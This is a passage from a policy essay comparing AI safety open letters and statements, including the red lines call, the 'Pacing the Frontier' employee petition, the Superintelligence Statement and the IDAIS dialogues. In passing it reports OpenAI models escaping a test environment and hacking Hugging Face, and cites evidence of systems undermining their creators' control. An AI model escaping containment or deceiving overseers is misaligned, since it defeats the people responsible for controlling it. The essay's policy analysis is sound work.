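Segerie answered that other industries set limits without an obvious place to draw the line. A regulator might allow a nuclear plant a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, but could have chosen 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. In Segerie's view, what matters is having a limit, and a technical body can update the details as the science changes. This is a good answer to the complaint that any threshold would be arbitrary. It is less convincing on how easily governments could apply one, because engineers know far more about how reactors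 fail than anyone knows about how people might lose control of an AI system.

He accepted part of the criticism. The negotiations "could be painful at some point", he wrote, but countries had negotiated other treaties. He also thought 300 media mentions were already "pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized". The call met that standard within days, though a statement of concern with the same signers might have received as much coverage.

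### What governments had done by December 2026

The UN Security Council debated AI in the week of the launch, and Bengio told its members about the call. According to Segerie, almost all of them favored regulation or some kind of red line. China and France spoke against weapons that kill without human control, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding ban on them within a year. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI.

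The organizers then held six workshops in five countries in six months. They report that six subjects, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety, came up independently at every workshop. That is encouraging, but people can agree that cyberattacks are a problem and still disagree about which AI system a company must not release. At an event in Geneva in 2026, participants still wanted "a shared understanding of what constitutes a red line", according to the digital rights group Global Network Initiative. They thought this understanding should come from human rights law, which would lead to quite different red lines from Segerie's risk thresholds.

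The campaign also needed a government to lead it. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda that followed the call, lists finding a country to champion an agreement as a remaining task, and asks what the alternatives are if the plan fails. The organizers had hoped that states would endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026. In their account of the following months, they mention their own workshop there but no endorsement.

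Their next opportunity was the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva that July, which they hoped would produce a list of clear and verifiable red lines. Guterres appealed there for worldwide controls on AI, according to Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). But two months later the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for countries to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

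National leaders came closest to responding on 21 September, almost exactly a year after the call. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders and ministers asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and bring states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds. They did not name the thresholds. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among the countries represented, but the United States and China were not.

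The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). When the call came out, Transformer had predicted that American opposition would keep it from changing much.

In November, six governments and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), as the Prime Minister of Canada announced. They committed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which outsiders will be able to check.

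According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), two weeks later Guterres asked countries to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would mean by late 2027. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that the following day he again urged them to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. He had wanted that treaty finished by then.

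At the start of December, governments were not close to an agreement on red lines. They had moved toward each other on testing and incident reporting, but the call's signers had wanted prohibitions.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The employees published their petition on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools".

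People who don't think anyone should slow down yet can still sign a statement that asks for the tools to do so. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that companies might have to change pace together at some point, which would be difficult and "needs prep". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to slow down later, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

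The word "pace" also helps, because it doesn't specify a speed. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. He compared pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, or at least not one that nobody can turn off. Dean Ball said that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's".

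The signers also never mention extinction in the text, though some of them think about it a lot. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%. He still endorsed the text as written and thought it was probably close to the best possible for that level of consensus.

A little under half of the early signers worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reported that the researcher Andrew Trask counted the names from three companies on the evening of the launch and compared them with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

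| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are weak evidence of what the other 96% think. Some of them may not have seen the petition, and LinkedIn counts salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the one conspicuous absence. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition as companies.

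John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The 2023 extinction statement could not do this, since its signers had only called reducing the danger a priority. After July 2026, senior researchers at rival companies could see that their counterparts also thought they might need to slow down together. They still did not know when the others would want to slow down, or by how much. Schulman added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

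### Was the wording too soft?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the petition clause by clause and found most of it too gentle. Mowshowitz replied to each point. He thinks the drafters could not have said more without losing signatories.

| Wording | Soares | Mowshowitz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A better future "is not guaranteed" | If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once | Agreed that this was the softest sentence |
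| "To realize AI's potential" | Treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care | Too harsh, but he would have preferred "potential upside" |
| "address emerging risks" | Readers will think of recent hacking, while signers may mean machines replacing humanity | Ambiguous on purpose, and rightly so |
| "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight" | Useless against machines that rapidly improve themselves | They help somewhat, and people can argue later about whether they are enough |
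| "Building on work already underway" | Pretends that companies have the problem under control | A pitch to the White House, which prefers to extend existing policy |
| "pace" | A "weasel-word" | A very strong choice |

Soares called the statement's sentence about automated research "solid", was glad that the signers admitted society might need to buy time, and welcomed their clear request for help. But he thought they should have said that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control, since the word "may" already kept the claim from being too strong.

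Soares and Mowshowitz agree about the danger and mostly about what the petition's sentences mean. Soares judges the petition by what engineers in a mature field would say if they thought their product might kill everyone, while Mowshowitz compares it with other texts the same employees might have signed. An employee could accept both judgments by signing the petition and then saying publicly that it was too weak.

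Nobody tested another version, so Mowshowitz can't prove that many people would have refused to sign one that said "stop", but the signers' comments support him. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI, however, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll wanted an indefinite ban to be among the options. Soares's sentence would have suited Gao and Carroll, but viemccoy might well not have signed it.

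The organizers let signers speak more frankly in personal comments. When the petition had 1,171 signatures, its website carried 76 of these comments, some much more alarming than the shared text. This partly answers Soares, because officials can learn from the comments how frightened some signers are, but only if they read past the statement.

Soares was right that readers would misunderstand the statement, but at least one prominent reader made the opposite mistake from the one he feared. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their top scientists had called for "a pause button". He then told the companies to pause. The signers had asked for something like a pause button, but had deliberately avoided asking anyone to pause.

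### Filling in the missing intervention

Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, pointed out that the petition doesn't specify what form any intervention would take. He added that it doesn't contain the evidence about risks and the speed of progress that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz conceded both points but thought it would have been "a serious mistake" to include either. Fist suggested starting with the government's ability to monitor AI development, more transparency from companies and better enforcement of export controls on chips.

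Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond preferred to begin with American companies and deal with China later. He proposed a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act that would exempt the companies from some antitrust rules, so they could share safety practices, pay for independent testing and follow a common procedure for delays. The Next Web listed other proposals, including Dario Amodei's idea of an agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could halt a dangerous release.

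The petition's critics also had to guess what intervention it was asking for. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed themselves down. The signers had asked for an international effort, which would presumably include China, but without a proposed agreement Catalini could not judge whether China would have a reason to join or could get away with cheating. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the companies "could just stop". Others suspected the companies of trying to keep out smaller competitors, and a reader can't rule that out without knowing what rules the companies have in mind.

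In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder and one of the signers, called the situation a "giant collective action problem" in which companies and governments need a way to coordinate. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagreed that companies had to wait for that. He thought the danger had become so great that a company would be better off stopping even if its rivals continued, and that each company that stopped would make it easier for the next to do so. If Irving is right, a request for coordination tools could give companies an excuse to continue until somebody builds them.

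### Did the petition change anything?

Soon after the petition, the US government and six technology companies reached an agreement, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The petition may not have led to it, because the government had other reasons to act. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed people inside and outside the companies. Nolan also reported that the Trump administration had been restricting powerful models in the two months before the petition. Anthropic had to suspend two of them for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another.

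The employees had asked the US government to support an international effort, but the accord was an agreement between the White House and American companies. In the same month, Trump told the UN that he rejected international control.

There is better evidence that the employees' petition influenced other governments. The employees and the 22 leaders both began a sentence with the aim of realizing AI's potential, then named industry, government and society. The employees wrote that these "may need the option to buy time", and the leaders wrote that they "must act now". Both texts then discuss addressing risks and strengthening oversight. The leaders' drafters almost certainly worked from the petition and made its cautious sentence more urgent. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI that week.

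Aguirre welcomed the talk of pacing but said the situation required "practical solutions". He wanted every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for significant harm and halt work on AI that improves itself.

### When open content helps and when it postpones the dispute

Governments sometimes agree to cooperate first and settle the content later. In 1985 they signed a convention in Vienna on protecting the ozone layer, without limiting any chemical. Two years later they agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol, which the red lines organizers cite as a precedent. But the governments that negotiated in Montreal had already signed the Vienna convention. Most signers of the red lines call were scientists, campaigners or former officials, and they left the hard work of settling the content to governments that had promised nothing.

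Leaving the content open also does little to answer someone who objects to having an agreement at all. It let the organizers avoid disputes about particular red lines and gain signers from rival countries and companies. But the US government objected to international control, which every version of the call would have involved, so the organizers could not have met its objection by leaving out more details.

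The 2015 weapons letter specified what should be banned, yet eleven years later Guterres was still asking countries to start negotiating. The missing details are therefore too simple an explanation for the missed deadline.

Leaving a question out of a statement can be dangerous if governments sign the final agreement without settling it. A commenter on the call's launch post cited the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no way of checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then massively expanded its secret weapons program. Segerie replied that his team knew this history and had put enforcement and verification in the text because of it. That was a sensible choice. Countries can argue for years about where a line should be, but a line that nobody can verify may be worse than none if only honest countries respect it.

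A year after the call, two of its organizers, CeSIA and The Future Society, backed a specific limit. They joined a third group in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which asks governments to limit AI that improves itself until companies can do it safely, but leaves them to set the exact threshold. By 28 September, four days after publication, the statement had the support of 22 organizations and nine individuals, far fewer than the call had at launch. That fits Segerie's fear of losing signers, but the months his team spent recruiting for the call could also explain the difference.

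The employees' petition postpones a different dispute. Ball would accept progress faster than today's and Gao wants to slow the race, so they may disagree as soon as anyone proposes a speed. But to enforce either speed, a government has to know which companies are training large models and how much of the research AI is doing, and it needs inspectors who can check. Fist's first steps would serve both men. The petition could therefore lead to useful work before its signers settle their disagreement, as long as somebody starts building the tools. If nobody does, they may have to settle it during an emergency, without the means to enforce what they decide.

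## Is a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence minimal or specific?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in". This is roughly the reverse of what the employees did nine months later, when they asked for tools and left the goal open.

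The sentence is only eight words longer than the 2023 extinction statement, but it demands a specific outcome. The signers specify what nobody may build, but not the law, the enforcer or the penalty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, placed it between the extinction statement and the 2023 pause letter in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thought it was more prescriptive than calling the risk a priority, but not a call to pause now.

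The preamble is milder than the call itself. In it, the Future of Life Institute writes that it wants to create common knowledge of how many people "oppose a rush to superintelligence", and many people could oppose a rush without wanting a prohibition. The preamble also contains the statement's only definition of superintelligence, which is AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In its launch press release, the institute wrote "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone on most tasks but had a poor long-term memory might be superintelligent under the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

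### Why the institute replaced the pause with a condition

The organizers told TIME that they started a new campaign on superintelligence because it could arrive in as little as one to two years. Anthony Aguirre said that only a "widespread realization among society at all its levels" that people don't want superintelligence was likely to stop AI companies. He thought people already believed this but did not feel free to say so. The organizers kept the text minimal to attract a diverse group of signers, although Aguirre thought meaningful change would take regulation. Max Tegmark wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*.

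These accounts explain the new subject and the short text better than they explain the switch from six months to a condition. The objections to the 2023 pause letter suggest a reason for the switch, since any fixed number of months would have put some people off. A six-month pause could also have ended with the safety problems unsolved. But the institute gave up a deadline that anyone could check, so a company can now train its next model and say that it isn't superintelligence.

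The new target persuaded at least a few people to sign, including two who help fund research on the risk. In Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, they explain that they had held off on earlier "pause AI" appeals. One signer, commenting on a copy of Mowshowitz's post, thought the prohibition should also cover artificial general intelligence, because nobody could work toward that and be sure of not reaching superintelligence. Another reader replied that there probably wasn't enough consensus for this yet.

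### Who would judge the two conditions?

The signers don't say which scientists count toward a "broad scientific consensus" or how many of them must agree, although the institute had required 90% support for each principle at Asilomar in 2017. Surveys of AI researchers give very different impressions depending on the question, so a government that wanted to poll them would first have to choose the wording.

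The word "will" also makes the condition stricter than it looks. Scientists might agree that superintelligence *can* be developed safely because somebody has found a method. To agree that it *will* be, they must also trust its developers to use that method. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeated both conditions but changed "will" to "can", a condition that would be easier to satisfy.

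In the debate in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark proposed that a company make a quantitative case that it could keep its system under control. Independent experts with no money at stake would accept or reject the case, as they do for new drugs. A government could set this up, but a small panel could approve a system while half the field objected, so its approval would not amount to a broad consensus.

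Public buy-in is easier to measure but harder to define. The signers don't say whether they mean the American public or the world's, and the institute's evidence is American. In the poll it released with the statement, 64% of US adults opposed developing superhuman AI, at least for now. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would accept it once people had confirmed it was safe and controllable. If the 30% never changed their minds, support could not exceed 70%. The institute might accept that as "strong", since it called 73% support for regulation "overwhelming".

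Tegmark summarized the poll as showing that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who favored fast, unregulated development, including about 31% who were in neither that group nor the 64%.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. Probably few did, since inventors rarely asked the public first. Aguirre complains that AI companies haven't asked either. Another appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, requires "clear and broad public consent" rather than buy-in. Consent suggests that people have decided something, perhaps by voting, while buy-in might mean only a favorable poll.

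Ball told Tegmark he would not be very concerned if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected all nine justices to say no. But he worried that a panel that included union representatives might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. Under the second condition, the public could do the same even after scientists had agreed that the system was safe. People who think the public has a right to make this decision will see that as an advantage.

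### Who signed, and who was missing

CBS News reported that the organizers tried to appeal to Donald Trump's supporters. Besides Steve Bannon, they recruited the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump backer. Other signers included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mike Mullen, the most senior US military officer under presidents of both parties.

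The signers had different reasons for signing. Tegmark, who talked to many of the first signers, said that Mullen saw a loss of control as a threat to national security, whoever or whatever took over. Bannon feared that American workers would come to depend on handouts. Some religious leaders objected to people in San Francisco building what they jokingly called a god.

The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign the call for a prohibition. Futurism noted the absence of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter. Tegmark said he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers but had not expected them to sign. He sympathized with them because he thought competition gave them no choice.

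*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all said they would slow down if they could, or wished for more time, which is close to what the statement proposes. The challenge is reasonable because a government prohibition would also bind their competitors. But an executive could want to slow down without wanting to wait for public approval.

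Some people in the industry did sign. TIME reported that Leo Gao was the only current OpenAI employee among the signers at launch. By the time the Future of Life Institute published *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed too, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

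### Can anyone assess a ban without a mechanism?

In the debate, Ball objected to what the ban would become as law, because a law would have to define superintelligence. He expected that by about 2030 a model would solve the outstanding problems in mathematics, beat any human at coding and legal reasoning, and speed up AI research. He did not think such a model would be inherently dangerous, but he argued that many plausible definitions would forbid it. In practice, he thought, governments would allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7.

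Ball thinks researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a prohibition, governments would have to authorize one group to do this, giving it a monopoly on an extremely powerful technology. Ball worries more about tyranny than about losing to China.

Ball's argument depends on the statement's conditions as much as on its prohibition. According to Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever", and that the part about waiting for proof of safety bothered him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the organizers included that part as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would really have stayed silent about a permanent ban.

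Stuart Russell had already given a milder interpretation in the launch press release. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he wrote. In his view, the signers were only asking for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might well cause human extinction. A rule against selling a drug until its maker shows that it is safe is both a prohibition and a safety requirement. Russell's description therefore fits the first condition, on safety, but not the second, because drug companies don't need to show public buy-in. The institute also undercut him by using "ban" in its newsletter's headline.

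In the debate, Tegmark moved toward Russell's interpretation. He said a law would not have to define superintelligence, only the harms that companies must show their systems won't cause, such as overthrowing the government. Ball replied that this was a licensing system, not a ban, and later remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the actual statement. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast and signed the statement, dislikes the idea of a drug-style regulator for AI. He thought Tegmark's reliance on the comparison with drug regulation supported Ball's point that it would be hard to turn the sentence into good policy.

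Other defenders said that nobody should judge a statement as if it were a bill. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out plans. Tegmark said the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He said that Americans had agreed on the need for a law against child pornography before experts settled whether a child was someone under 16 or under 18. The comparison shows that people can sensibly oppose something before they have defined it. But Americans already knew what the clear cases looked like and disputed only the borderline ones. Ball and Tegmark disagree about a central case, a model that outperforms people at most intellectual work and stays under control.

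Mowshowitz applied Ball's test to Ball's own position. He argued that if Ball opposes any effort to prevent superintelligence, Ball is in effect supporting a policy of building it soon after it becomes possible, and that "does not feel like a nice policy to sign" either. Mowshowitz also thought the ban's loudest critics had little to fear from it, because most of them believed superintelligence was years away, and any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development until then.

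A detailed version of the prohibition could be very different from the one-sentence call. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since described what it "could look like in practice". The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times that. Smaller runs, down to a hundredth of the limit, would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research on better algorithms. People could keep using existing models, but the halt might last for decades.

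So a mechanism is possible, and people can assess it. Scher and colleagues list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, some risk of authoritarianism and the end of America's lead. They also admit that the political will does not exist. Their proposal supports Ball's prediction that a detailed version would be unpleasant to sign. It also shows how little the signers had settled, since Mowshowitz expected almost no effect for years if the critics were right about timing, while Scher's group would stop companies from training larger models as soon as the agreement came into force.

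Vagueness alone can't explain Ball's opposition, since the employees' petition he signed in July 2026 says even less about mechanisms. He had told Tegmark that he would be open to a statement saying "we need to investigate". His two decisions are consistent because a badly designed government study of how to slow AI down would waste some time and money, but a badly designed prohibition could create the monopoly he feared. Missing details matter more when a statement would force people to do more. Ball and Tegmark also disagreed about the danger. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. Tegmark thought that without regulation the chance of losing control was over 90%.

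### What the longer declaration added

In March 2026 a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has 33 principles. The coalition wrote it in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026). The prohibition on superintelligence is one of the 33 principles. Others would deny AI systems legal personhood, require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and protect children from emotional manipulation.

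The institute tested many of the principles on 1,004 likely US voters. These results come from the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

| Principle | Voters who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| People should have the authority and capacity to override AI systems | 85% |
| Powerful AI systems must have an off-switch | 83% |
| Executives responsible for catastrophic harm or prohibited AI aimed at children should face criminal penalties | 77% |
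| Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development | 77% |
| Developers should be legally liable for defects and inadequate safety controls | 73% |
| Nobody should develop superintelligence until both conditions are met | 69% |

The prohibition had the lowest support of any individual principle the institute reported, although only 9% disagreed with it. More voters supported prosecuting executives, a much more specific demand. The results suggest that specific demands need not be unpopular, but the poll's sponsor helped write the principles, and few people would defend an executive who had caused a catastrophe.

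The organizations that endorsed the declaration include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, parents' groups and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. No frontier AI company is on the list. Bannon, Susan Rice, Yoshua Bengio and Russell endorsed both the declaration and the shorter statement as individuals.

Under the strict clause model, if each principle has a 90% chance of acceptance, 31 people in 1,000 would accept all 33. But in this model a clause can only reduce support, and some of these clauses probably attracted supporters. A parents' group, for example, may care far more about chatbots that befriend children than about superintelligence. Many of the groups also had a chance to shape the text before they endorsed it.

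The signatories agree only "with the spirit of" the declaration's principles. Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, endorsed the declaration but noted in writing that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they can become policy.

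## What do leading scientists agree on when they write the policy out?

Since 2023, several groups of scientists have written the detailed policy texts that open letters usually leave for later. If organizers are right that experts disagree over details, these groups should have found it hard to agree on the texts.

### "Managing extreme AI risks"

In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, Bengio, Hinton and 22 others posted a policy paper online, and an extended version appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) has 25 authors, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, four professors at Chinese universities, and David Krueger, who had initiated the extinction statement. In the abstract, they call it a "short consensus paper" but also write that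 there is "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

Their most exact demand is that major technology companies and public funders spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They describe a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, although a company could meet the target and still spend twice as much on making its models more powerful. An auditor would also have to decide what counts as safety. The scientists' list of research problems includes making models behave reliably in new situations, which companies need to do anyway to sell a good product.

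The authors want developers to prove that their plans are safe by writing a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will keep risks within limits set by the government. Outside auditors would get access to the model's inner workings from the start of development, and the developer would be liable if its safety claims later proved false. Governments would also need the power to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if they saw worrying capabilities. Until such laws exist, the authors want companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which set out the safety measures they will take if a model has a specific dangerous capability.

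Between the two versions, the authors kept the one-third rule and made other demands stricter. In 2023 they asked for regulators to get access to advanced systems before deployment, while in the Science version they called for auditors to have access throughout development. They also added the section on safety cases. The computer scientist Trevor Darrell joined, and none of the original authors left.

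The paper makes at least sixteen demands. Under the strict clause model with 90% acceptance per clause, the organizers would have had to ask about 135 people to find 25 who accepted them all. They probably asked far fewer, because coauthors can change a clause they dislike instead of refusing to sign.

Many of the demands are also conditional. The authors propose rules that become strict automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. They argue that people who disagree about how advanced AI will become can still support safety cases, since it is easier to show that a weak system is safe. Someone who expects little progress can accept such a rule because they would expect it to apply rarely, which wasn't true of the six-month pause.

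### How the International Dialogues drew red lines

Four of the paper's authors, Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, also convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) that October. At each dialogue, a small group of Chinese and Western scientists meets for a few days to write a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, runs the dialogues.

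The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI safety summit. They called for "coordinated global action" on safety research and governance, and repeated the demand that a third of R&D spending go to safety. They wanted governments to define red lines and shut down any system that crossed one, but did not say what the lines should be.

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists filled in that gap. They spent the first day discussing research and possible regulation, and recommended prohibiting the development of AI systems that can:

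- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- deceive their creators
- enable people to build weapons of mass destruction
- conduct cyberattacks

On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to IDAIS, the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

The Venice statement of September 2024, the letter by three Turing Award winners and other scientists that Fortune covered, concentrated on how to enforce such limits. Its text, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposes an international body that would get every state to adopt a minimum set of measures. These include registering models, disclosing information about them and setting "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response. The body could later set standards for verifying compliance, and states could refuse market access to any country that did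 not meet them. The Beijing signers had already suggested the same penalty, with an international audit to decide which countries met the standards. The Venice signers also wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for independent research on verification, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *AI could soon be beyond our control*.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists focused on deception. They cited evidence that some existing systems could undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and tended to do so. They wanted developers to evaluate and monitor advanced models before and after deployment. They also called for red lines that outsiders could verify, and for an international body to coordinate standards. A year later, the dialogues' website listed no further meeting.

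Most of the demands became more exact, but the one on funding became vaguer. By the Venice statement, the one-third rule had become a call for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI R&D.

The website lists 20 signers for Oxford, 25 for Beijing and just over 30 for Venice, so the number rose as the texts became more detailed. However, the organizers chose whom to invite, and 11 people signed all three. The Beijing signers included the head of Zhipu AI and a research chief at ByteDance, both Chinese companies that train large models. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice, is the only person on the three lists who is listed as an employee of a leading American AI company.

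The Beijing red line on self-improvement is worded exactly, but it leaves a lot of room for argument about how closely a human must be involved. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites it as a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. By August 2026, Anthropic's AI systems were doing 26% of the company's internal R&D work with only high-level supervision. One signer could reasonably see this as a system improving its successor without proper approval, while another could reply that managers had approved the project.

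### What the Singapore Consensus left out

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore and wrote the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. They included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, officials from several governments, and a member of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

The scientists agreed on what to study but left out what governments should do. The document groups research problems into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after deployment. Each area has detailed subtopics, which make the text long and technical, but none of it commits anyone to a law. An OpenAI researcher and a campaigner for a ban can both want better ways to measure whether a model is deceptive, even if they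 would use the results very differently.

That kind of agreement is still useful for policy, because nobody can enforce a red line against deception without a reliable test for it. The scientists in Shanghai called for verifiable red lines three months later.

### Three detailed texts in autumn 2026

By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all publicly supported letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of testing organizations, published its conditions for such an arrangement in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people, including Hinton, signed the document.

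The signers say that evaluation organizations should not be owned by frontier AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on what the evaluators find. They also say each company should give several of these organizations access and let them say publicly where they disagree. The evaluators would examine safeguards, training practices and any serious incidents as well as the models. David Duvenaud, a signer who once led an evaluation team at Anthropic, said companies should not be "grading their own homework" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

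The detail was useful because the companies had already accepted the general idea. A company could have kept a vague promise by hiring a consultancy that depended on it for other work, but anyone could point out that this did not meet the letter's conditions.

The strongest published criticism, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), is about the evaluators themselves. It points out that people move between the forum's twelve member organizations and AI companies. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many members also grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have long funded work on extinction risk. The letter tells evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, but its minimum rules on independence cover only ties to AI companies, so a shared donor would not break them.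 This is a fair objection to the letter's idea of independence, but it would apply equally to a one-sentence letter calling for "independent evaluators", so the letter's extra detail did not create the dispute.

Ten days later, more than 20 researchers published a paper on what could happen if AI took over most AI research. They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity. The researchers warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help build better AI systems so quickly that years of progress take months or less. People might then have little time to notice a problem and respond.

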